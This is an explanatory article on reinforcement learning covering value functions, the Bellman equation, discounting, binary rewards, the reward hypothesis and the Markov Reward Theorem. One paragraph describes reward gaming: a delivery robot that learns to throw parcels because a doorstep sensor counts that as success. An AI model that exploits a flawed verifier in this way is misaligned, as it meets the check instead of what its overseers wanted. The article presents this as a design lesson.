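# Value functions and success-or-failure rewards: which problems they can express and solve

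## What is a value function, and how does it differ from a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a large total reward. A reward is a number the system receives after a step or at the end of an attempt. The system often also learns a value function from its experience, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a given situation. In a chess program, the point for winning is a reward, and the program's estimate on move 20 that it would win seven games in ten from the current position is a value.

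Rewards and values both attach a number to a situation, but people, or a program they have written, decide what earns a reward, whereas the system has to estimate values. Values depend on the rewards, on how the surroundings respond and on the system's own behaviour. The idea of scoring a position by its long-run prospects is older than the field. Claude Shannon suggested it for chess programs in 1950.

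The simplest reward is the success-or-failure reward, or binary reward, which is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it did not. If success counts the same however late it comes, the value at any point in an attempt is the probability of success from there.

### Agent, environment and return

The learning system is the agent, and everything the agent cannot change at will is the environment. At each time step t, the agent observes the state Sₜ, which describes the current situation, and takes an action Aₜ. The environment then produces a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. By convention, the environment computes the reward, even when that computation runs on the same machine as the agent, because an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task to solve.

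The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions and a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For this to hold, the state has to include whatever else affects what happens next, such as a robot's remaining battery charge. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current step.

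A delivery robot must get a parcel to a door, and at the start it can choose a shortcut or a safe route. The shortcut takes one step, which gets the robot to the door with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails. The safe route takes two steps. The first always gets the robot to a halfway point, and the second gets it to the door with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails. The reward is 1 on arrival and 0 on every other step, including a step on which the attempt fails.

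The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards in one attempt, with later rewards possibly discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. A robot that takes the safe route and arrives receives rewards of 0 and then 1, so its return is γ.

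Since chance plays a part, the same policy can give a different return each time. The value function removes the chance by averaging. It comes in two forms, one for states and one for actions:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s], the expected return from state s when the agent follows policy π;

The action-value function, Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a], is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards.

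Without discounting, the halfway point has a value of 0.8, as the robot has only one action there. At the start, Q is 0.6 for the shortcut and 0.8 for the safe route, which are their success probabilities. V at the start depends on the policy. It is 0.6 for a robot that always takes the shortcut, 0.8 for one that always takes the safe route, and 0.7 for one that tosses a fair coin.

The example also shows how reward differs from value. Moving from the start to the halfway point earns a reward of 0, and so does failing on the shortcut. But the value is 0.8 after the first step, because the robot still has four chances in five of success, and 0 after the second, because it has none. Now suppose someone clears the shortcut of obstacles, so that it works nine times in ten. The reward is unchanged, since arrival still earns 1, but the shortcut's value rises to 0.9 and it becomes the better choice.

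Another difference is that an agent can correct a mistaken value function through experience, but not a mistaken reward. If the robot wrongly predicts that the shortcut works nine times in ten, further attempts will earn less reward than predicted and reveal the error. The agent has nothing to check the reward itself against, so more experience only makes it better at earning the mistaken reward.

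### The Bellman equation

Values would be hard to compute if each one required a separate average over every possible future. A simple property of the return avoids this. Taking γ out of all the terms after the first gives

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ(Rₜ₊₂ + γRₜ₊₃ + …) = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁.

The return from now is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step. Taking the expected value of both sides turns this into a statement about values:

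Vπ(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γVπ(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s].

The replacement of Gₜ₊₁ by Vπ(Sₜ₊₁) relies on the Markov property. Once the robot is at the halfway point, its prospects do not depend on how it got there. With the probabilities spelled out, the equation becomes

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γVπ(s′)],

where the inner sum runs over all next states s′ and rewards r. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked on such problems in the 1950s. In words, the value of a state is the average of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, over everything the agent might do and everything that might then happen.

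For the coin-tossing robot, with the value of any finished attempt set at 0, the equation at the start reads

V(start) = 0.5 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) + 0.5 × (0 + γ × 0.8) = 0.3 + 0.4γ,

which is 0.7 without discounting, as before. A problem with n states yields n such equations in n unknowns. They have exactly one solution if γ is below 1 or if every attempt is certain to end.

The equation also gives a way of finding better policies. The coin-tossing robot's value at the start is 0.7, while the safe route is worth 0.8, so a robot that always takes the safe route must do better. In general, switching to actions whose Q exceeds the current V can never make a policy worse, and in a finite problem repeated rounds of evaluation and switching end at an optimal policy. The values of an optimal policy satisfy their own version of the equation, in which the agent's average over actions gives way to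 a maximum:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV*(s′)].

An agent that knows V* needs to look only one step ahead to act well over the long run, because the value of the next state already accounts for everything after it. An agent that knows Q* can pick the action with the highest value without looking ahead at all. For most problems of interest, however, V* and Q* can't be computed exactly. Backgammon, for example, has roughly 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a table with one entry each. Agents for such problems use a neural network that estimates the value of a new position from similar positions it was trained on.

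### What discounting does to a probability of success

The optimal value at the robot's start is the larger of 0.6, the value of the shortcut, and 0.8γ, the value of the safe route. The shortcut's reward comes immediately, so its value does not depend on γ. The safe route's reward comes one step later, so it is discounted once. The two routes have equal value when γ = 0.75, and the shortcut is better when γ is lower. With γ = 0.7, for example, the safe route's value is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is less than 0.6.

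| Discount factor | Shortcut | Safe route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | safe route |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 | safe route |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | equal |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.56 | shortcut |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | shortcut |

For every factor below 0.75, then, an agent that maximises its expected return will choose the route that fails more often. This is not an error, because a discounted value depends on how soon success comes as well as on how likely it is. One can still read the value as the probability of success in a modified problem, where the attempt has a 1 − γ chance of ending at random after each step. With γ = 0.7, a robot on the safe route would continue past the first step 70 per cent of the time and then arrive 80 per cent of the time, which gives 0.56 again.

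Raising the factor from 0.7 to nearly 1 only moves the problem to longer tasks. If the safe route took n extra steps, its value would be 0.8γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, the safe route is better for up to 28 extra steps, and the shortcut is better from 29 onwards. In a task of several hundred steps, even a factor this close to 1 can therefore determine whether a reliable method or a quick gamble has the higher value.

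The effect also depends on how the designer codes failure. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. Without discounting, the shortcut is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the safe route 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the order is the same as with 1 and 0. With discounting, the safe route is worth 0.6γ, and the shortcut becomes the better choice only when γ falls below one third. Discounting now shrinks the penalty for failure as well as the reward for success, so the delay reduces the safe route's value by less.

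In tasks that never end, such as running a chemical plant, an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit, which leaves nothing to maximise. With a discount factor γ below 1, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to the finite amount 1/(1 − γ). Discounting also expresses that speed matters. If a robot in a maze earns 1 for getting out, with no discounting and no time limit, every policy that is certain to get out eventually has a value of 1, however long it takes. A designer who wants a quick escape has to add either discounting or a small penalty for each step. γ = 1 is better when the designer cares only whether the attempt succeeds and attempts are certain to end. The discount factor is therefore part of the statement of the task, although designers often treat it as a technical setting.

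### Two ways to estimate a value

The calculations so far used known success probabilities. An agent normally has to learn values from attempts, which it can do in two ways.

The first is to wait for the final result. Monte Carlo estimation records the return that followed each visit to a state and averages these returns. A robot that has taken the safe route 100 times without discounting will have an average that typically lies within about 0.04 of the true 0.8. Instead of storing every return, the agent can move its current estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new one:

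V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(Sₜ)].

Suppose the robot always takes the safe route, α is 0.1, and the robot's value estimates so far are 0.5 for the start and 0.7 for the halfway point. The robot arrives, so the return from the start is 1 and the new estimate for the start is 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. Had it failed, the estimate would have dropped to 0.45.

Temporal-difference learning does not wait. It corrects each prediction by means of the next one, using the Bellman equation as a recipe for the update:

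V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)].

When the robot reaches the halfway point, it has received no reward, but it is now in a state with an estimated value of 0.7, compared with 0.5 at the start. Without discounting, it raises its estimate for the start to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.7 − 0.5) = 0.52 before the outcome of the attempt is known. When it reaches the goal, it raises its estimate for the halfway point to 0.7 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.73. On the next attempt, the estimate for the start will move towards 0.73 instead of 0.7. In this simplest form of the method, the effect of a success spreads backwards through the states by one step per attempt.

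The Monte Carlo target is right on average but noisy, because each attempt yields 1 or 0, never the true value of 0.8. The temporal-difference target is steady in this example, but it starts out wrong because 0.7 is also an estimate. It improves as the later estimates improve. Temporal-difference learning also makes better use of shared states. If robots from five different starting points pass through the same halfway point, every attempt improves the estimate for that point, which in turn improves the estimates for all five starting points. It also works in tasks that never end, where there is no final return. Monte Carlo estimation suffers less when the description of the state leaves out something important, because it does not rely on the values of later states. There are also intermediate methods, and training methods that don't use a value function.

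Both methods estimate the same quantity, and neither shows whether the reward was a good one. In a small problem like this one, both estimates converge to 0.8, the value the Bellman equation gives, if α shrinks suitably over time and the robot keeps visiting each state.

### The reward hypothesis and three questions about a reward

So far the reward has followed easily from the task. Arrival is good, so arrival earns 1. The field generally assumes that a goal can always be expressed as a reward in this way. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ..." of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) cites a web page that Sutton wrote in 2004 and the 2018 textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto as sources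 for the hypothesis. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* also dates it to 2004.

In the robot's problem, the single number is the 1 or 0 on each step, the cumulative sum is the return, and the expected value of that sum is the value function. The hypothesis therefore amounts to the claim that having a goal can be understood as trying to make a value function large. This is a strong claim because it implies that there is only one scale of merit and that a gamble is exactly as good as its average result.

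Bowling and colleagues point out that if one accepts both Sutton's hypothesis and John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. They distinguish Sutton's hypothesis, which concerns only what goals are, from a broader one that David Silver and colleagues proposed in 2021. The broader hypothesis is that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

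The reward hypothesis is a working assumption. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes it as central to current reinforcement learning theory and its applications. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it among three dogmas that have shaped the field. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, use mathematical counterexamples to reject it, while Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions on a person's preferences under which it holds.

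*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the question of what a task is from the question of how to convey it to a learning agent. In the paper's example, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Reward is her means of conveying the task to Bob. Alice may know far more about the task than Bob can perceive, and she may not think of it in numerical terms. This view of reward raises three questions.

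**Can a reward express the task?** This question would arise even for an agent with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of its environment. Abel and colleagues say that a reward expresses a task in a given environment if the values it produces rank the possible behaviours as the task requires. Suppose Alice's task is for Bob to take the route most likely to succeed. The reward of 1 for arrival expresses this task at γ = 1, where the safe route has the higher value, but not at γ = 0.7. A different reward would fix this case, for instance one that adds 0.1 for reaching the halfway point, which raises the safe route's value to 0.66. But Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

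**Can an agent learn from the reward?** A reward may state the task perfectly and still give an untrained agent little to learn from. If the robot's delivery took 500 correct moves in a row, its first ten thousand attempts might all earn 0. If every value estimate also started at 0, none would change under either method, because all the returns and predictions would be 0. A reward that is zero on nearly every step or in nearly every attempt is called sparse. Abel and colleagues discuss Jonathan Sorg's distinction between two roles of reward, which are to define the task and to guide the agent so that the task is easier to learn. These roles can conflict. A chess program that earned points for capturing pieces would get feedback much earlier than one that earned a point only for winning, but it might learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

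**Does the reward match what people want?** The verifier is the test, program or judge that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. Suppose the robot's verifier is a pressure sensor on the doorstep, and throwing the parcel from the pavement triggers it 95 times in 100. The value of throwing is then 0.95, which accurately predicts the reward, and an agent that learns well will throw the parcel every time. The reward is precise and easy to learn from, but it specifies the wrong task, because the owner wanted the contents intact. Abel and colleagues note how hard rewards are to specify, and they cite a remark by Michael Littman and others about the difficulty of putting a number on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. They also mention research in which well-meaning designers wrote reward functions that led to behaviour nobody intended.

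## Which tasks can be stated as success or failure?

A designer states a task as success or failure by choosing which possible attempts count as successes. These attempts form the success set. Without discounting, a policy's expected return is the probability that its attempt is in the success set.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) formalises such tasks by dividing the states in which an attempt can end into successes and failures. A state may contain the whole history of the attempt, so success can depend on anything that happened along the way, including the order of events. Tasks that depend on history in this way are harder to turn into rewards for single steps.

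### Choosing the success set

In a game, the success set consists of the games that the agent won. In chess, the designer must also decide whether draws count as successes. A player who draws every game has a success probability of 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. A player who wins three games in ten and loses the rest has a success probability of 0.3 either way, so the decision about draws determines which player ranks higher.

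When the task is to reach a place, the success set contains the attempts that get there, and the designer can add conditions on how they do it. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network to write out routes through 17-by-17 mazes and measured how often it reached the goal by a shortest possible route. A looser success set would also include longer routes that reach the goal.

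Such a condition can make a large difference when success is judged by software tests. In another experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite slow programs to run faster. Before training, 74.4 per cent of its attempts were incorrect, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster than the original, and 2.1 per cent were correct and faster. If success means passing every test, the untrained model succeeds about a quarter of the time, and it could succeed every time by returning the original program. If success also requires a gain in speed, copying always fails and the model starts from a success rate of 2.1 per cent.

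When the task is to prove a theorem, a program called a proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof, and the success set contains every text it accepts. The reward is 1 for any accepted proof, even a needlessly long one, and 0 for a proof with a single gap, however good the idea behind it.

With a budget, an attempt succeeds only if it finishes the task and stays within the limit. The delivery robot's shortcut takes one step and works six times in ten, while its safe route takes two steps and works eight times in ten. The safe route is better with a limit of two steps, but it can never succeed with a limit of one, so the shortcut is then better. The state now has to include the number of steps left, because the halfway point of the safe route has a value of 0.8 with one step left and 0 with none. Spending less than the limit earns no extra reward, so a project with a budget of £100,000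 succeeds equally whether it costs £10,000 or £99,000.

Any yes-or-no question about a finished attempt can define success, and designers can combine such questions with "and", "or" and "not". But each attempt still counts only as a success or a failure. Many tasks have more than two levels of outcome, such as chess in tournaments that award half a point for a draw.

### Replacing a score with a random label

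A tournament organiser who wanted to record only wins and losses could decide each draw by tossing a fair coin. A draw would then give a 50% chance of a full point, which has the same expected value as half a point. The player who always draws would still average 0.5, and the player who wins three games in ten would still average 0.3.

Russo uses the same device for any score between 0 and 1. If an attempt has the score Y, a random draw gives it the label R = 1 with probability Y and R = 0 otherwise. The draw takes place once, and the label then stands as the outcome of the attempt. For an attempt with a given score, the average label is Y, so averaging over all the attempts that a policy might produce gives

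E[R] = E[Y].

Replacing the graded score with the success-or-failure reward therefore leaves each policy's expected reward unchanged, so the same policy is still best.

Suppose that an excellent result scores 1, an adequate one 0.6 and a failure 0. Policy A always produces an adequate result. Policy B produces an excellent result half the time and otherwise fails. The expected score is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. If each result is randomly labelled a success with probability equal to its score, these are also the policies' probabilities of success. A designer could instead count every result at or above a fixed bar as a success. If the bar is "adequate", A always succeeds and B succeeds half the time. Raising the bar to "excellent" makes B the better policy, because A then never succeeds and B still succeeds half the time.

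| Reward | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded score | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Random label | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Fixed bar at "adequate" | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Fixed bar at "excellent" | 0 | 0.5 | B |

The device also covers tasks that give rewards along the way. If the return G of an attempt always lies between a known minimum m and a known maximum M, then (G − m)/(M − m) is a score between 0 and 1, and this rescaling leaves the order of the policies unchanged. Suppose a robot earns 10 for arriving, loses 1 for each step and has at most ten steps. Its return lies between −10, if it never arrives, and 9, if it arrives on the first step. An attempt that arrives on the third step has a return of 7, so it gets the label "success" with probability 17/19, or about 0.89. If the original task discounts later rewards, G includes that discounting, and the final label is not discounted.

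Random labels require only that the score has limits. In the program-rewriting experiment, the reward for a correct program was its speed-up over the original, so a program that ran ten times as fast earned 10. A speed-up has no obvious maximum, so a designer using random labels there would have to choose one, say 100, and treat every larger speed-up as 100.

### The standard gamble

Decision theorists use the standard gamble to obtain numbers like the 0.6 for an adequate result. The method is part of the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, and Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) describe it in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*. A person compares receiving an outcome x for certain with a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The utility of x is the value of p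 at which the person has no preference between the two.

An adequate result has a utility of 0.6 if the person considers it as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of an excellent result and a 40 per cent chance of failure. Random labelling replaces each adequate result with this gamble, so only the best and worst outcomes remain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also established when a person's preferences yield consistent numbers of this kind. Bowling and colleagues apply the theorem to gambles whose outcomes are whole histories of an agent's observations and actions. The theorem has four conditions. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, either preferring one or judging them equally good (completeness). If X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X must be at least as good as Z (transitivity). If the person prefers X to Y, they must prefer a 30 per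 cent chance of X to a 30 per cent chance of Y when the other 70 per cent is the same in both gambles (independence). If Y lies between X and Z, some gamble on X and Z must be exactly as good as Y (continuity), which guarantees that the standard gamble has an answer.

If a person's preferences meet these conditions, each history can be assigned a utility so that the person ranks gambles by their average utility. The designer can choose only the zero point and unit of the scale. If attempts have a maximum length and there are finitely many observations and actions, there are finitely many possible histories, so the designer can set the worst utility at 0 and the best at 1. If the designer then labels each attempt a success with probability equal to the utility of its history, a gamble's average utility equals its probability of success.

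Success-or-failure rewards can therefore express every task of limited length for which the designer's preferences meet the four conditions. The result is broad because the reward can depend on the entire attempt and the label can be random. It does not cover how easily an agent could learn from such a reward, or preferences that break one of the conditions.

### Success as meeting an uncertain target

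One can produce the same labels by leaving the score alone and drawing the bar at random. If every bar between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a score of 0.6 clears the bar 60 per cent of the time. The expected score of a policy is therefore its average chance of clearing a random bar, which Ramasubramanian and colleagues write as

E[Y] = ∫₀¹ P(Y > b) db,

where b is the height of the bar. In the example, a random bar amounts to a customer who will be content with an adequate result with probability 0.6 and will insist on an excellent one with probability 0.4. Policy A satisfies this customer 60 per cent of the time and policy B 50 per cent of the time. If it were only 50 per cent likely that an adequate result would do, the two policies would be equally good.

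Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that the whole theory of expected utility allows this reading. The expected utility of a gamble, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the probability that the gamble turns out at least as well as an independent random benchmark. Bordley and LiCalzi extended the result to Leonard Savage's version of the theory, in which the probabilities are also the person's own judgements, and they credit Karl Borch with a closely related approach in 1968. If T is the uncertain target, the translation between the two theories is

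U(x) = P(x ≥ T).

Bordley and LiCalzi conclude that if a person obeys Savage's axioms, nobody could tell from their choices whether they were maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target. In the second case, the utility of an outcome is the probability that it meets the target. They point out that a government contractor often has an exact specification to meet, while a commercial firm usually has to guess what its customers require.

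In these terms, a fixed bar is a target that the designer knows for certain. Its utility function is 0 below the bar and 1 at or above it. This suits a contractor whose client will reject anything below the specification and pay nothing extra for anything above it.

The uncertain target can also explain caution. If low targets are the most likely, each improvement over the worst outcome raises the chance of success by less than the one before, so a safe middling result is worth more than a gamble with the same average. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that, in a person's mind, the target might represent an imperfectly known threshold, the value of declining to choose, or a standard of what the person can fairly expect, but they admit that none of these fully convinces them. The mathematical equivalence holds whatever the target represents, and a designer who sets a target for an agent has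 an actual one to be uncertain about.

The equivalence with expected utility requires the target to be statistically independent of the outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi illustrate this with an investor whose target depends on inflation. Suppose the investor needs a return of 3 per cent in a year of low inflation and 6 per cent in a year of high inflation, and both are equally likely. One fund returns 5 per cent only in low-inflation years, another returns 5 per cent only in high-inflation years, and each returns nothing otherwise. The first fund meets the target half the time and the second never does, yet any score based only on the return would give both funds the same average.

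Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) characterise standard expected utility as the case in which the benchmark is independent of the options. A success-or-failure reward can also handle a benchmark that depends on the options. For an investment judged against inflation, for example, the designer can include the inflation rate in the record of the attempt and define success by the return and inflation together.

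### The price of random labels

Random labels preserve the average but add noise. To see how much, suppose an experimenter tries policies A and B n times each and wants the true difference between them, 0.1, to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a difference from chance.

With graded scores, A always scores 0.6, so its variance is zero, while B's is 0.25. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25/n), which equals 0.05 when n = 100. With random labels, A succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, so its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The standard error becomes √(0.49/n), and keeping it at 0.05 requires n = 196, nearly twice as many attempts.

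In general, the variance of the label is

Var(R) = Var(Y) + E[Y(1 − Y)].

The extra term is 0 for attempts that score 0 or 1 and largest for attempts that score 0.5. Labels therefore add nothing for policy B and a lot for policies that consistently score near 0.5.

With success-or-failure rewards, the number of attempts needed to tell A and B apart also grows with the range of the scale. Suppose the scale must leave room for an outcome ten times as good as "excellent", which neither A nor B ever produces. An excellent result then scores 0.1 and an adequate one 0.06, so the probabilities of success fall to 0.06 for A and 0.05 for B. Telling them apart takes about 4,160 attempts each. With graded scores it still takes 100, because the variation in scores shrinks along with the difference between A and B.

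A designer who already has graded scores therefore has little reason to replace them with random labels, unless the training method needs a yes-or-no result. Russo studies one such method, called success conditioning. The agent makes many attempts, discards the failures and learns to imitate the actions it took in the successes.

### What a fixed bar discards

In practice, designers who need a yes-or-no result usually set a fixed bar. In the example, a bar at "adequate" widens the gap between A and B from 0.1 to 0.5, and by the same rough calculation about four attempts each are enough to tell them apart. So few are needed because this bar exaggerates A's real advantage, but a bar at "excellent" produces an equally large gap in favour of B.

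Russo quantifies both effects for success conditioning. He proves that using a bar instead of random labels multiplies the improvement in the agent's choice at a given state by two factors. The first is how much more the chance of success varies between actions, relative to its average. The second is the correlation between how good the actions look under the bar and how good they are under the true score.

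Suppose an agent begins by choosing A and B equally often, which gives an average score of 0.55. If it then imitates its successes under random labels, it chooses A with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55 per cent of the time, and its average rises by about 0.005. With the bar at "adequate", it chooses A two thirds of the time, and its average rises by about 0.017, more than three times as much. With the bar at "excellent", none of the successes come from A, so the agent stops choosing A and its average falls to 0.5.

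A bar that is too high can thus reward volatility. Russo illustrates this with a choice among 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. One machine pays 0.9 on average, with little variation. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, mostly in amounts close to 0 or 1. The reliable machine pays more than 0.8 about 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for a typical volatile machine. But it pays more than 0.99 only about 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for the volatile machine. Russo finds that moderate-to-high bars improve the agent's true average much more than random labels do, but bars above a certain height make the agent worse than it was at the start.

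A success threshold discards all differences among the results that meet it, even if it ranks the main options correctly. Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured this loss in a task of locating objects in photographs. For each photograph, a neural network proposes a rectangle around the object by choosing each of four coordinates from 50 possible values. The rectangle's score is the area it shares with the correct rectangle, divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1. A rectangle of the right size scores 0.5 if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, 0.75 if shifted by a seventh, and 0.9 if shifted by a nineteenth.

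The researchers trained networks on three versions of the reward and kept all other settings the same. The first version gave 1 for a score above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the second did the same with a threshold of 0.75, and the third was the graded score itself. They then tested the networks on new photographs and recorded how often the most probable rectangle exceeded each of three quality levels. The approximate results were as follows.

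| Reward in training | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.75 | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bar at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Fixed bar at 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Graded score | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Training with either bar did no worse than training on the graded score when results were measured at that same bar. A user who needs only a rough location would have done as well with the bar at 0.5 as with the graded score. Training with a bar did worse at stricter thresholds. Of the rectangles that exceeded 0.5, about half also exceeded 0.9 after training on the graded score, compared with only about one in forty after training with the bar at 0.5. Training with the bar at 0.75 matched the graded score at 0.75 but fell behind it by 0.24 to 0.39 at 0.9.

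The researchers trained on the two bars with MaxRL, which maximises the logarithm of the success probability and so gives more weight to photographs on which success is rare. They trained on the graded score with their own method, TailRL, which maximises the average logarithm of the probability of clearing a bar, taken over all bars from 0 to 1. TailRL is identical to MaxRL when the reward is binary, so the comparison isolates the effect of the bar, but the size of the loss from using a bar might differ under ordinary training, which maximises the expected reward. A graded score does not guarantee a good result either. The researchers also trained on it with GRPO and RLOO, two standard methods that maximise the expected score, and both did worse than TailRL in average score and in the share of photographs above 0.5.

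Ramasubramanian and colleagues repeated the comparison with four different numbers of sampled rectangles per photograph. With more samples, the network trained on the graded score kept improving at the stricter quality levels, while the networks trained with a threshold levelled off. Every rectangle above the threshold earned the same reward of 1, so those networks could not learn from the extra samples which rectangle fitted best.

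## When can a goal be turned into rewards for single steps?

A designer who can tell good attempts from bad ones can reward an agent at the end of each attempt. But most reinforcement learning methods expect a reward at every step that depends on that step alone, called a Markov reward. To use these methods, the designer has to find rewards for single steps whose sum ranks whole attempts correctly. Bowling and colleagues worked out when such rewards exist.

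Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between gambles on histories. A history is a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. The preferences are defined without reference to any environment, which only determines how likely each history is under a given policy. They compare two policies by the gambles each produces on n-step histories. One policy is at least as good as another if its gamble is at least as good for every n beyond some point, so the definition also covers tasks without a fixed end.

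The designer's preferences must first meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions from the previous section: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Every history h then has a utility u(h), and the designer ranks gambles by their average utility. Bowling and colleagues set the utility of the empty history, before anything has happened, to 0.

### Rewards that depend on the whole history

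The four conditions are already enough if the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. The designer simply pays the agent for each change in utility. If the history so far is h and the next step is t, the reward is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h followed by the step t. When the agent adds up these rewards, all the intermediate utilities cancel and the sum is the utility of the complete history. For a success-or-failure goal, the agent gets 1 on the step that brings success and 0 on the others.

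This solves the problem only in theory. Whoever computes the reward has to remember the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an observer with limited memory may be unable to do so. The agent has to keep track of the history too, and with ten possible steps at each moment, there are 10²⁰ histories of length 20, about as many as there are positions in backgammon. Abel and colleagues therefore doubt that rewards of this kind are a reasonable target for learning. A value function also loses the advantage of shared states, because robots that reach the same halfway point from different starting points have different histories.

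### The fifth condition

A Markov reward requires a further condition that limits how much the past can matter. Suppose the designer prefers history A to history B, and put the same step t in front of both. If t always earns the same reward, that reward cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the difference between A and B, multiplied by the discount factor γ(t) of the step:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

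Bowling and colleagues want a condition on preferences, so they turn this equation into a comparison of gambles. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A), and dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns the coefficients into probabilities. The designer must be indifferent between

- a gamble that gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise, and
- a gamble that gives t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and A otherwise.

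This is temporal γ-indifference. When γ(t) = 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses. Suppose t is a minute's wait for a lift, A is a delivery with the parcel intact and B is a delivery with the parcel crushed. In the first gamble, the coin decides between a wait followed by an intact delivery and a crushed delivery with no wait. The second gamble moves the wait to before the crushed delivery. Both gambles give an even chance of a wait and an even chance of a crushed parcel, and the condition requires the designer not to care whether the wait comes with the intact parcel or the crushed one.

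The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues states that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

For the main part of the proof, let A be any history h and let B be the empty history, whose utility is 0. The equation u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A) then becomes u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), so the reward r(t) is u(t), the utility of the step t on its own.

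The result has the same form as the recursion for the return, which led to the Bellman equation, except that each step may have its own discount factor. A factor of 1 on every step gives a plain sum, and a constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting. A factor of 0 cancels everything that follows, as if the attempt had ended. The designer cannot choose these factors for convenience, because they follow from the preferences. Rearranging the equation gives

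γ(t) = [u(t·h) − u(t)] / u(h)

for any follow-up history h whose utility is not 0. If the goal fits the theorem, every such h gives the same answer. Bowling and colleagues also describe an algorithm that constructs r and γ from the designer's preferences between single steps and the same steps taken twice. With n such items to sort, its running time grows in proportion to n log n.

### Two earlier theorems

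Pitis (2019) had already derived a version of this equation from seven axioms in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. Four are the classical axioms, applied to pairs of a starting state and a policy. The most important of the other three is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank its plans for the future the same way just before and just after it takes an action. In his version, the discount factor depends on the state and the action, and it can exceed 1 on some steps as long as future rewards are still discounted in the long run.

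Pitis used an example to argue that a single fixed discount factor is too restrictive. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, and it can jump down to a lower path but never climb back up. The designer assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path and 0 to staying on the middle one, along with utilities for the high path and several routes with jumps. With γ = 0.9, rewards that match the utilities of the high path and the routes with jumps give −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, reversing their order. Pitis shows that the order is wrong for every fixed factor below 1, although the original utilities violate none of his axioms.

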